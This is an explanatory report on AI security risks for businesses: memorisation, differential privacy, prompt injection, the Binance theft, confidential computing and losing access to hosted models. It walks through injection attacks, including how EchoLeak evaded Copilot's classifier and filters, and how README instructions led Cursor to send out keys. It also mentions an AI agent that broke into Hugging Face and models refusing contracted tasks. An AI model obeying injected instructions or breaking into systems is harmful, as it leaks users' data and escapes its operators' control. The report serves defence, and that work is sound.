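Developers usually stop training when a model no longer improves on examples it hasn't seen. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that this prevents much of the memorisation but protects rare facts least. Improvement on ordinary examples kept raising the average score, so training continued, and the model could memorise the rare facts on each extra pass. More training data and smaller adjustments to the weights also reduced memorisation. Model size had no consistent effect if training stopped at the right time.

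### Differential privacy

These precautions reduce memorisation but guarantee nothing. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the training process, which includes some randomness. The process is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

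Here S could be the set of models that reveal a particular customer's phone number when prompted. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The term δ (delta) is a small extra allowance and should be close to zero.

Suppose ε is 2 and δ is negligible. Since e² is about 7.4, an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent without the customer's record has a probability of at most about 7.4 per cent with it. This limit is very effective at protecting random secrets. If a model trained without the record had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the customer's nine-digit account number, including the record could raise that chance to only about seven in a billion. The limit holds whatever method an attacker uses, even if they have the weights.

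The training program limits how much each example can change the weights and then adds random noise. The noise hides the effect of any single example but also makes learning slower and less accurate.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, from the beginning. It set ε at no more than 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's researchers tested about a million training samples and found no memorisation, although every earlier Gemma model had shown some. The model performed much worse than an ordinary one of the same size:

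| Test (scores in per cent) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The researchers compare VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Newer training methods in Gemma 3 may account for some of the gap between it and VaultGemma.

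The guarantee covers a sequence, not a person, and VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times. If someone's details appear in two sequences, ε is effectively 4, and the limit in the earlier example rises from 7.4 per cent to about 55 per cent. If they appear in seven, the guarantee offers almost no protection. A company using this method should therefore treat everything it holds about one customer as a single record.

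### Whether to fine-tune on customer records

An insurer that wants an assistant to answer questions about its customers' claims should remove duplicates and recognisable secrets from the records before any fine-tuning. This takes little effort and does not usually make the model worse. But Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that models still memorised some passages that appeared only a few times, and a search for passwords will not find an unusual medical history. Having another model rewrite the records does not fully solve the problem either, because *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that rewritten text can still reveal whose data went into it.

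Training with differential privacy offers a privacy guarantee, but the insurer may lose much of the benefit of fine-tuning. In tests by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, it reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only when most of that benefit was lost. Szep and colleagues had better results on the hospital reports, where it cut one measure of leaked names by more than 60 per cent, though training was unstable.

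Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a compromise called TRAP. The developer trains a second model on half of the records and penalises the main model whenever it is more confident about a token than the second model. This removed most of the memorisation with little loss of quality. However, the main model learns from only the other half of the records, and nobody has tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and adapts.

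The third choice is to leave the records in a database and have the assistant look up the relevant claim for each question. The insurer can correct or delete a record at once and block clerks who have no right to see it. It cannot set such permissions on facts stored in a model's weights. However, an assistant with excessive access can retrieve the wrong documents, and its conversation logs can leak.

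For facts about individual customers, the database is the better choice. The assistant needs current information, and a fine-tuned model may get the details of a claim wrong or give an old version of them. Fine-tuning is more useful for teaching a style or a task, such as sorting letters by urgency, and the insurer can often do that with a smaller set of cleaned examples. If it must train on full records, it should restrict the model to people who are allowed to read all of those records.

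### Samsung and the providers' policies

Customer data can also enter a model's training set if an employee pastes it into a chatbot and the provider trains on conversations. In May 2023, Samsung barred generative AI tools from its own devices and internal networks after finding that staff had uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg, Samsung feared that it could not retrieve or delete data held on outside servers and that other users might eventually see it.

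There is no public evidence that ChatGPT ever reproduced Samsung's code, but the fear that it might had some basis, because models do memorise code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew a well-known programming test after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions almost word for word. Those solutions were public, however, and a few pages that one engineer pasted into a chat would be much less likely to be recoverable from a trained model. The copy of the code on OpenAI's servers was a more immediate risk than the possibility that a model would reproduce it.

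The major providers now treat business and consumer accounts differently. OpenAI has said since March 2023 that it does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer agrees, and it later applied the same default to its business versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic's commercial terms also rule out training on customers' content. Google makes a similar promise for the paid version of its Gemini API but reserves the right to use data from the free version to improve its products.

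People with personal accounts have less protection by default. OpenAI may train on their ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking Claude's consumer users whether it could train on their data, and said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed. An employee who uses a personal account for work can therefore put company data into a training set even if the employer has a contract that forbids training on it.

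A provider can promise not to train on data without promising to delete it, so code pasted into a business account may still end up in the provider's logs.

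## AI assistants with broad access: Microsoft 365 Copilot and Binance

An assistant that looks up records doesn't have to memorise them, but it needs permission to open them. Some products give the assistant access to a person's whole mailbox, and others let it run commands on the person's computer. An outsider who can influence the assistant may be able to use its access.

### The confused deputy

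Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it has legitimate access and someone who lacks that access gets the program to use it for them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's article *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination, the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

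The insurance clerk's claims assistant has the same weakness if it searches the document store with the application's permissions instead of the clerk's. Searching with the clerk's permissions fixes this, but it doesn't help when the misleading text comes from someone else, such as a claimant whose letter the assistant reads for the clerk.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

The developers' instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents reach a language model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to follow some parts over others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model applies the same calculations to the whole sequence. Only its training makes it ignore an instruction in a claimant's letter, and that training sometimes fails. When hostile instructions arrive in a document, web page or email that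 the user didn't write, researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. A website might look up a customer with the command `SELECT * FROM claims WHERE name = 'Smith'`, inserting whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks. A visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` changes the condition to `name = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. The second half is true of every row, so the database returns everyone's claims. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database interprets the command without using the name, so nothing the visitor types can change the command's meaning.

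A language model has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterised query, so the NCSC doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. The agency worries that developers who expect a similar cure will trust a partial defence too much. It advises them to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with ordinary code outside the model.

Tests of partial defences support this advice. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks, adapting their attacks to each one. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Even a much better filter may not stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each of 300 differently worded emails had an independent 1 per cent chance of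 getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the research group Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. Microsoft registered it as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical. Copilot answers questions using its user's emails, Teams chats and documents. It can open only what the user can open, so it already had the protection that the claims assistant lacked.

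The attacker needed only to send the victim an email, which the victim did not have to open. If the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email directed the model to take sensitive details from those documents and add them to the web address of an image. When the victim's browser requested the image to display the answer, the request sent the details out without the victim having to click on anything.

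Microsoft's defences included a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed links to outside sites, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from. Aim Labs got past the classifier by wording the email as advice to a human reader. It got past the filter with a link format that the filter missed, and past the browser rule by sending the request through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed.

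Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure, so customers had nothing to install. It published few details about the fix and said that no customers were affected. Because Microsoft runs the service, it is better placed than anyone to know, but outsiders can't check its claim.

### Prompt injection in coding agents

Copilot could leak what it read, but a coding agent can often run programs too. Aim Labs found a similar flaw in the code editor Cursor, whose developer fixed it in July 2025. In the attack The Hacker News describes, a user connects Cursor to the workplace chat service Slack, and an attacker posts a message in a public channel. When the user asks the agent to summarise recent messages, it reads the attacker's instructions to add a new tool to Cursor's settings file, with a command that starts the tool. Cursor ran such commands as soon as they appeared in the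 file. It asked the user to approve the edit, but the command had already run by then.

Researchers at another firm, HiddenLayer, hid instructions in the README file of a GitHub project. If a user asked Cursor to set up the project, the agent would search the user's files for keys and send them to the attacker, and the user would see nothing odd. Cursor had a list of forbidden commands, but attackers could evade it by writing a command slightly differently. Cursor's developer replaced it with a list of permitted commands, which is a better design but doesn't give complete protection. The security firm Tracebit devised an attack on Google's coding tool, Gemini CLI, in which the user first had to permit a harmless search command. Poor checking in the tool then let the attacker run other commands.

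These were all demonstrations by researchers, but criminals used victims' own AI assistants in an attack in August 2025, when they published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. The malware prompted any AI coding assistant it found on the machine to search for credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware could have run the search itself, so using the assistants mainly saved the attackers some programming.

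### The Binance theft

Thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Most public information about their method comes from an initial report, published on 3 November, that Binance says is still subject to independent review.

The attackers first succeeded in June. An engineer who helped run Binance's wallet software wanted to install an AI coding tool and instead downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. The download came from a malicious search advertisement, according to Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026). Binance noticed, replaced the engineer's computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and who worked with him.

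In September someone posing as a project director contacted a different engineer through a real job-hunting site. After interviews with a fictitious personnel officer and chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding exercise onto his work computer. It contained malware that Binance's security software missed. Binance called this "zero-day malware". A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about, and the security analyst Will Dormann objected that there is no such thing as zero-day malware, in a post quoted by Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). In his view, Binance was using the word to excuse itself.

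On 20 October the attackers used the job-seeker's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' computers. On one, which belonged to the engineer they had reached in June, they found a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs, on Binance's systems. Nine days later, working from the third engineer's computer, they used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a script. The transfers began at 20:05 UTC, and within four minutes five wallets had sent out 233 million XRP, along with other coins.

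A short expiry on the deployment token would have helped less here than in the thefts of model keys, because the attackers still controlled the engineer's computer and might have collected a new token. Requiring a second person to approve every deployment to the wallet systems would have been harder to get around, provided that person used a computer the attackers had not reached.

The attackers used the internal service that signs transactions for Binance's programs "to initiate transactions outside the normal withdrawal process", according to Binance, quoted in The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used*. They apparently did not steal any of the wallets' private keys. They also exploited EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature that lets an account delegate some of its rights to a program on the blockchain, and used the signing service to give their own program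 partial control of a Binance wallet.

The signing service was therefore a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. It had the authority to move the money, and attackers without that authority got it to do so for them. Before Binance's report came out, Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi said that a secure key hardly matters once an attacker controls software that can sign with it, according to The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). An hourly cap on the amount the service could sign for, with separate approval for larger sums, would have reduced the loss however the attackers got in, but it would also have delayed some large withdrawals by genuine customers.

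By early November, Binance and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group. Constantin (2026) notes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that North Korea denies it.

### What the AI tool did

Binance has not said what the internal tool was or how it gave the attackers control of two computers. Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*, a summary of newspaper reports, notes this, but many other articles do not. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a "flaw" in the tool, but the passages it quotes from Binance do not mention one. ITPro and The National also write that the attackers took over the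 engineers' "wallets", while other reports say they took over the engineers' computers.

Several explanations fit the little that Binance has published. The tool may have had permission to run commands on many employees' machines, so that anyone logged in as one engineer could reach the others' machines, in which case it was another confused deputy. The attackers may instead have altered the tool, or something it distributed, so that colleagues who used it ran malicious code. Prompt injection is also possible, perhaps through hostile text in a shared document that the other engineers' assistants read. Binance's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling" slightly favours an altered tool, while its decision to rebuild the tool's access controls suggests excessive permissions. Nothing public points specifically to prompt injection, so the theft shouldn't count as an example of it unless Binance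 releases evidence that it was.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The poisoned installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission were all familiar, and he says "none of it required a model". He adds that no earlier large incident had publicly raised the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Nx attack had raised it a year earlier, but with far smaller losses.

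Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, instead warns in The Block's *CZ calls for crypto security alliance as AI-driven attacks accelerate* (2026) that AI is speeding up hacking and that companies need AI to defend themselves. He may be right about attacks in general, but Segal's account fits the evidence about this one better, since Binance's published findings describe the attackers using Binance's AI and don't mention any of their own. Still, Segal may overstate the tool's importance. Attackers who already controlled one engineer's computer might have reached the other two by ordinary means, and nobody outside the investigation can tell how much the tool helped.

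Segal's advice has little to do with AI. Coding interviews normally involve running unfamiliar code, so he thinks it is hopeless to train engineers to recognise a fake one. He recommends running such code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that is deleted afterwards. He adds that engineers who suspect a trick may have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to a job search on a company laptop. An employer can remove that reason by promising in advance not to punish anyone who reports it. Segal has no information on whether this happened at Binance.

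### Permissions and outbound channels

Every company should limit its assistants to the requesting user's permissions, which also restricts the data an attacker can reach through a hostile document. But EchoLeak worked within those limits, because the victim was entitled to read everything that Copilot could have leaked. An AI tool that an employee has connected to a work account through OAuth could also leak data without exceeding that employee's permissions.

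The NCSC suggests a stricter rule that would limit an assistant to an outsider's level of access while it processes that outsider's text. Under this rule, Copilot could have summarised a stranger's email but not opened internal documents in the same step. The rule would also block some useful requests, such as asking whether a customer's complaint matches the company's records.

Another approach is to let the assistant read private data but stop it from sending anything out. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. For an office assistant, external communication is often the easiest to remove, since few people need answers that load images from unknown websites. But developers have to find every channel,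 and Microsoft's browser rule failed because a trusted service could forward the request. A coding agent needs more external access because it regularly downloads packages and documentation. Blocking outbound traffic also doesn't stop an agent from deleting files or making a payment.

### CaMeL and the cost of separation

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's CaMeL, the best-known attempt to separate untrusted text from actions, much as a parameterised query separates user input from database commands. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the meeting notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and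 fills in the name and address. Hostile text in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the first model never receives the notes.

Someone able to edit the notes could still change a value, such as by replacing Bob's address with their own, and the program would send the document to the wrong person without any change to its steps. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before the email goes out, ordinary code checks whether the recipient may have the document. If not, it blocks the email or asks the user.

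Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an assistant without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

That is a small loss to accept in an assistant with access to a company's mailboxes, but it could be larger in practice. The researchers wrote the security policies for AgentDojo themselves, while a company would have to write and maintain its own for every tool. Some requests also fit the design badly. For example, an assistant told to "do whatever this email asks" cannot plan its steps without reading the email. The guarantees also cover only actions that the policies restrict, so a hostile document could still make a summary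 false.

CaMeL weakens the most pessimistic reading of the NCSC's argument. The second model remains as easy to mislead as any other, but the code around it limits what it can do once misled. CaMeL would probably have stopped EchoLeak if its developers had treated loading an image as a way of sending data; otherwise, no policy would have applied.

### Human approval

A person can catch a harmful action that the other defences miss if the request for approval comes before the action and shows what will happen. Cursor's request came too late. A user might refuse a request that names the file and the outside address it will be sent to, but "Allow the assistant to continue?" doesn't tell them what they are approving.

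If an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day, people will also start to approve requests out of habit. Developers should therefore make it ask only before steps that could cause harm or are hard to reverse, such as sending a file outside the company, running a new program or moving money. CaMeL can reduce the number of requests, since it needs to ask only when an action would break a policy.

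Approval also depends on the security of the approver's device. In the second LiteLLM attack, the intruders used stolen logins to approve their own release. Binance's attackers controlled three engineers' computers, so a confirmation box on those computers might have offered no protection. Anyone approving a transfer of billions should use a separate device that shows the amount and destination and that neither the engineers' computers nor the AI tool can control.

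## Renting a model or running it oneself: data exposure and loss of service

Even an assistant with tightly limited permissions sends its prompts to whoever runs the model, usually an outside host. A company can choose a host that runs the model on protected hardware, or it can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The choice affects who can see the data, who has to fix security flaws in the system and who can cut off access to it.

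| | Ordinary hosted model | Hosted model in protected hardware | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read a prompt | The host, and anyone who breaks into its systems | In principle, only the software inside the protected environment | The company, and possibly the owner of any rented machines |
| Who patches the software | The host | The host | The company |
| Who can withdraw the service | The host, its suppliers or a government | The host, its suppliers or a government | A government can forbid its use, but the publisher cannot switch off a downloaded copy |

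### Promises to delete data

Customers of an ordinary host must rely on its promises about what it keeps. Many hosts store prompts and outputs for a limited time, often about 30 days, to investigate faults and abuse. Some offer business customers "zero data retention", which means the host discards the prompt and output once the request is finished. Customers can rarely check this, and the promise may not cover every service, as Notion found with Fireworks.

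A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI normally erased those chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as possible evidence.

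The order applied to ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans, its Team plan for small businesses, and ordinary use of the API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, or API customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already preserved. In a separate order that November, Wang told OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

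The order did not affect API customers with zero retention because OpenAI had no stored copies of their data. A promise to delete data after 30 days is much weaker, since a lawsuit during that time, for example, can delay deletion, and a break-in can expose the data. Companies with very sensitive prompts should therefore ask for zero retention even if they trust the host.

### How confidential computing works

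Zero retention does not stop the host from reading a prompt while the model is processing it. Computers commonly encrypt data on disks and networks but keep it unencrypted in memory, where an administrator, or an intruder with administrator access, can copy it.

Confidential computing encrypts the memory too. The processor keeps the key and decrypts data only inside a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. The host's operating system can start and stop the enclave but can read only encrypted data from it. Graphics chips do most of a language model's calculations, so they need similar protection.

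The customer also needs a way to check that the enclave exists, because a dishonest host could pass off an ordinary server as confidential. Remote attestation provides this check. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a private key built into the chip. The customer's program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the expected software. If both checks pass, the program sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.

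As with a signed model, passing the check does not show that the software is free of flaws.

### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI, a model host, built its business on this technology and had earlier promoted a private chat service with "verifiable privacy". In November 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, free software that the host used to run models, and was able to run code on one of NEAR AI's servers.

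SGLang has to handle readable prompts to pass them to the model, so it ran inside the enclave. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. Encrypting the memory did not help, because the intruder's code ran where the data was already decrypted. Attestation would probably not have raised an alarm either, since the server had presumably started with the approved version of SGLang.

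The data losses that NEAR AI has confirmed were from systems outside the protected environment. The intruder went from the server to a system behind an old chat product and downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users and some account balances. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use confidential computing. Logs exposed two customers' API keys. Blocking connections from the model servers to these older systems might have prevented most of these losses.

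NEAR AI revoked the credentials, fixed SGLang on all its servers and published its report on 9 November. It had paused its cloud service during the investigation, according to The Block, so customers whose data was never at risk also lost access.

Confidential computing is still useful against a curious administrator or an intruder who has reached only the host's ordinary systems. It also lets customers check whether a host has installed a security fix. Once SGLang's developers publish a corrected version, a customer can refuse to send prompts to any enclave whose hash matches the old one. Without confidential computing, customers have to take the host's word that it has installed the fix.

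### Self-hosted servers on the open internet

A company running SGLang on its own machines could have had the same flaw and would have had to fix it itself. The NEAR AI intrusion happened on a Sunday, when a small company might have had no one on duty. But an attacker first has to reach the server, which is much harder if it accepts connections only from the company's own network.

Many AI servers are not set up this way. In September 2026 researchers at Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, reported 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, which are addresses where programs answer requests. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that only 2 per cent, or about 735, used HTTP authentication, which requires a credential before a web request is answered. Such surveys generally send harmless requests to large numbers of internet addresses, or search an existing index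 of replies to such requests, and look for responses typical of AI software.

The other 98 per cent were not necessarily open to strangers, because a program may show its login page to anyone but still require a password. Some of the endpoints may have been decoys, like the ones Amazon uses to study attackers, or hobbyists' machines with nothing valuable on them. The count covers exposed endpoints that an attacker could try, and does not show how many attackers succeeded.

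Attackers do use exposed endpoints. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. The attackers stole credentials, set up ways to return and mined cryptocurrency. In July 2026 the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face also used an endpoint belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Modal's technology chief told Information Age that the customer had left the endpoint without a login, so anyone could run code there (*OpenAI rogue AI claims another victim*). Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

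Putting the server behind a company network and requiring a login would have blocked this kind of access. Neither measure is new or expensive. A hosted service normally comes with a login, but some popular programs for running models have none until the owner adds one, so a company that moves a model in-house to protect its data can end up exposing more of it.

### Outages, changed models and refusals

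A company should plan for losing access to a model, possibly permanently, as well as for leaks. Zeabur, one of the platforms breached in October 2026, said it would close.

Hosts also retire models, partly because each one they keep running takes up hardware. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days, after complaints. A business that uses a model through an API usually gets more notice, but it still has to test the replacement.

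A hosted model can also change without an announcement. Many hosts offer a general name that always points to the newest version, much like the movable tags that Trivy's attackers exploited. Requesting a dated version avoids this until the host retires that version. The host may still change its safety filters or the software around the model, so it makes sense to run the same test questions every week and compare the answers. Downloaded weights stay the same until the organisation running them replaces them.

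Providers sometimes cut off access for commercial reasons. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, said in June 2025 that Anthropic had withdrawn most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. At the time, OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf.

A hosted model may also refuse a particular job even when it is running normally, which is why Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate its July break-in. Nvidia cited the case when it launched an alliance to promote open models for security work, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so it benefits if more companies run their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that in some cases open models may help attackers more than defenders.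 His argument is about which models developers should publish, so a security team can accept it and still keep a model on its own machines for emergencies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also cut off a service that both the supplier and many of its users want to continue. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

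On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. In early March his department issued the formal designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system.

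Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The department then argued that Anthropic could supply a subverted new version. Cloud companies and the department test each new model before using it, but such tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor, so this possibility is hard to rule out for Anthropic or any other developer. The department conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models of this kind, so the remaining question was whether the department could trust Anthropic.

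On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and that the designation did not meet the terms of § 3252. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. The definition of a risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor as this kind of risk for enforcing restrictions honestly and openly (ABC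 News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The department's best argument is about availability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which is some evidence for this concern. However, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Anthropic's best argument is that it stated its restrictions in advance and offered to help the department move to another supplier, neither of which a saboteur would do.

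Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Michael said on television on 20 November that the company was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but the two restrictions in the court record are narrower.

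### How long it took to switch

Several civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within hours of the president's announcement. Three days later, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This review would have been more useful before the announcement. The nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause funded work that used Anthropic's models.

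A Defense Department memorandum of 5 March allowed 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the department still had classified work to move. A court had suspended one of the two designations for most of that period, so the delay cannot be attributed to technical difficulty alone. Still, the department needed more than six months despite its resources and other suppliers eager for the work.

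Contractors had less control over the timing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that those who rely on Claude for government work face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins its challenge. If Claude is inside a product bought from another company, a contractor without a bill of materials may not know that it relies on the model.

Running an open-weight model would not have solved this problem, because a ban on a product can also cover downloaded copies. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, proposed contract terms that restricted AI components developed or controlled by foreign entities. It later narrowed them, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). Under the original terms, a contractor might have had to remove a downloaded Chinese model even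 though nobody in China could switch it off.

### Two suppliers and a shared cloud

A second supplier can greatly reduce the time lost to outages, provided the two do not fail together. Suppose each supplier is available 99.5 per cent of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so one supplier is down for 0.005 × 8,760 = 43.8 hours a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, so both are down at once for about 13 minutes a year.

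Suppose both suppliers run on the same cloud, which fails a further 0.1 per cent of the time and takes both offline. This adds 0.001 × 8,760 = 8.76 hours of downtime a year.

| Arrangement | Time without a model each year |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 43.8 hours |
| Two independent suppliers | 13 minutes |
| Two suppliers sharing a cloud | About 9 hours |

In the last case, cloud outages cause almost all the remaining downtime. Replacing both suppliers with more reliable ones on the same cloud could save at most 13 minutes of downtime a year, while moving one of them to a different cloud could save nearly nine hours.

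Suppliers can share other weaknesses. Two hosts may both run SGLang, so one flaw could force both to shut down for repairs. A company may also send all its requests through one gateway, such as LiteLLM. This makes it easy to switch models, but no requests get through if the gateway fails. When a large supplier goes down, its customers may rush to its competitors and overload them.

Switching also takes time. If the first supplier's 44 hours of downtime consist of 20 separate outages and the company needs ten minutes to switch each time, it loses 3 hours 20 minutes a year, far more than the 13 minutes in the table. An automatic switch is faster but can send confidential prompts to the second supplier without anyone approving it.

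### The cost of a tested substitute

A second account is of little use if the company hasn't tested its application with it. Another model may format its answers differently, refuse different requests or make mistakes that the application's checks weren't designed to catch. The company should keep a set of typical tasks with known good answers and run them on both models whenever either one changes. It also needs a high enough usage limit on the second account, since a new account may not be allowed to handle the full load immediately.

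If an hour without the model costs an insurer $500, 44 hours of outages a year cost about $22,000. Keeping the substitute ready takes an engineer two days a month, or $19,200 a year at $800 a day. The substitute barely pays for itself if outages are the only risk. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance each year of losing the supplier for 30 days, that adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 720 × $500 = $18,000, and the substitute is clearly worthwhile. The 5 per cent is a guess, and an insurer with no government contracts might reasonably choose a lower figure.

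The calculation leaves out the added risk to confidentiality. A second host is another company that can read the prompts, and its API key is another credential that could leak. The insurer could limit this exposure by sending the second host only invented test cases until it needs the backup. It could also keep a smaller open-weight model on its own machines. That would not let another company read the prompts, but the insurer would have to patch the system all year for a few days' use. It might use that model only for urgent claims, such as one from a family whose house has flooded, and have clerks handle the rest by hand until the main service returns.

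## Security standards and laws applied to AI

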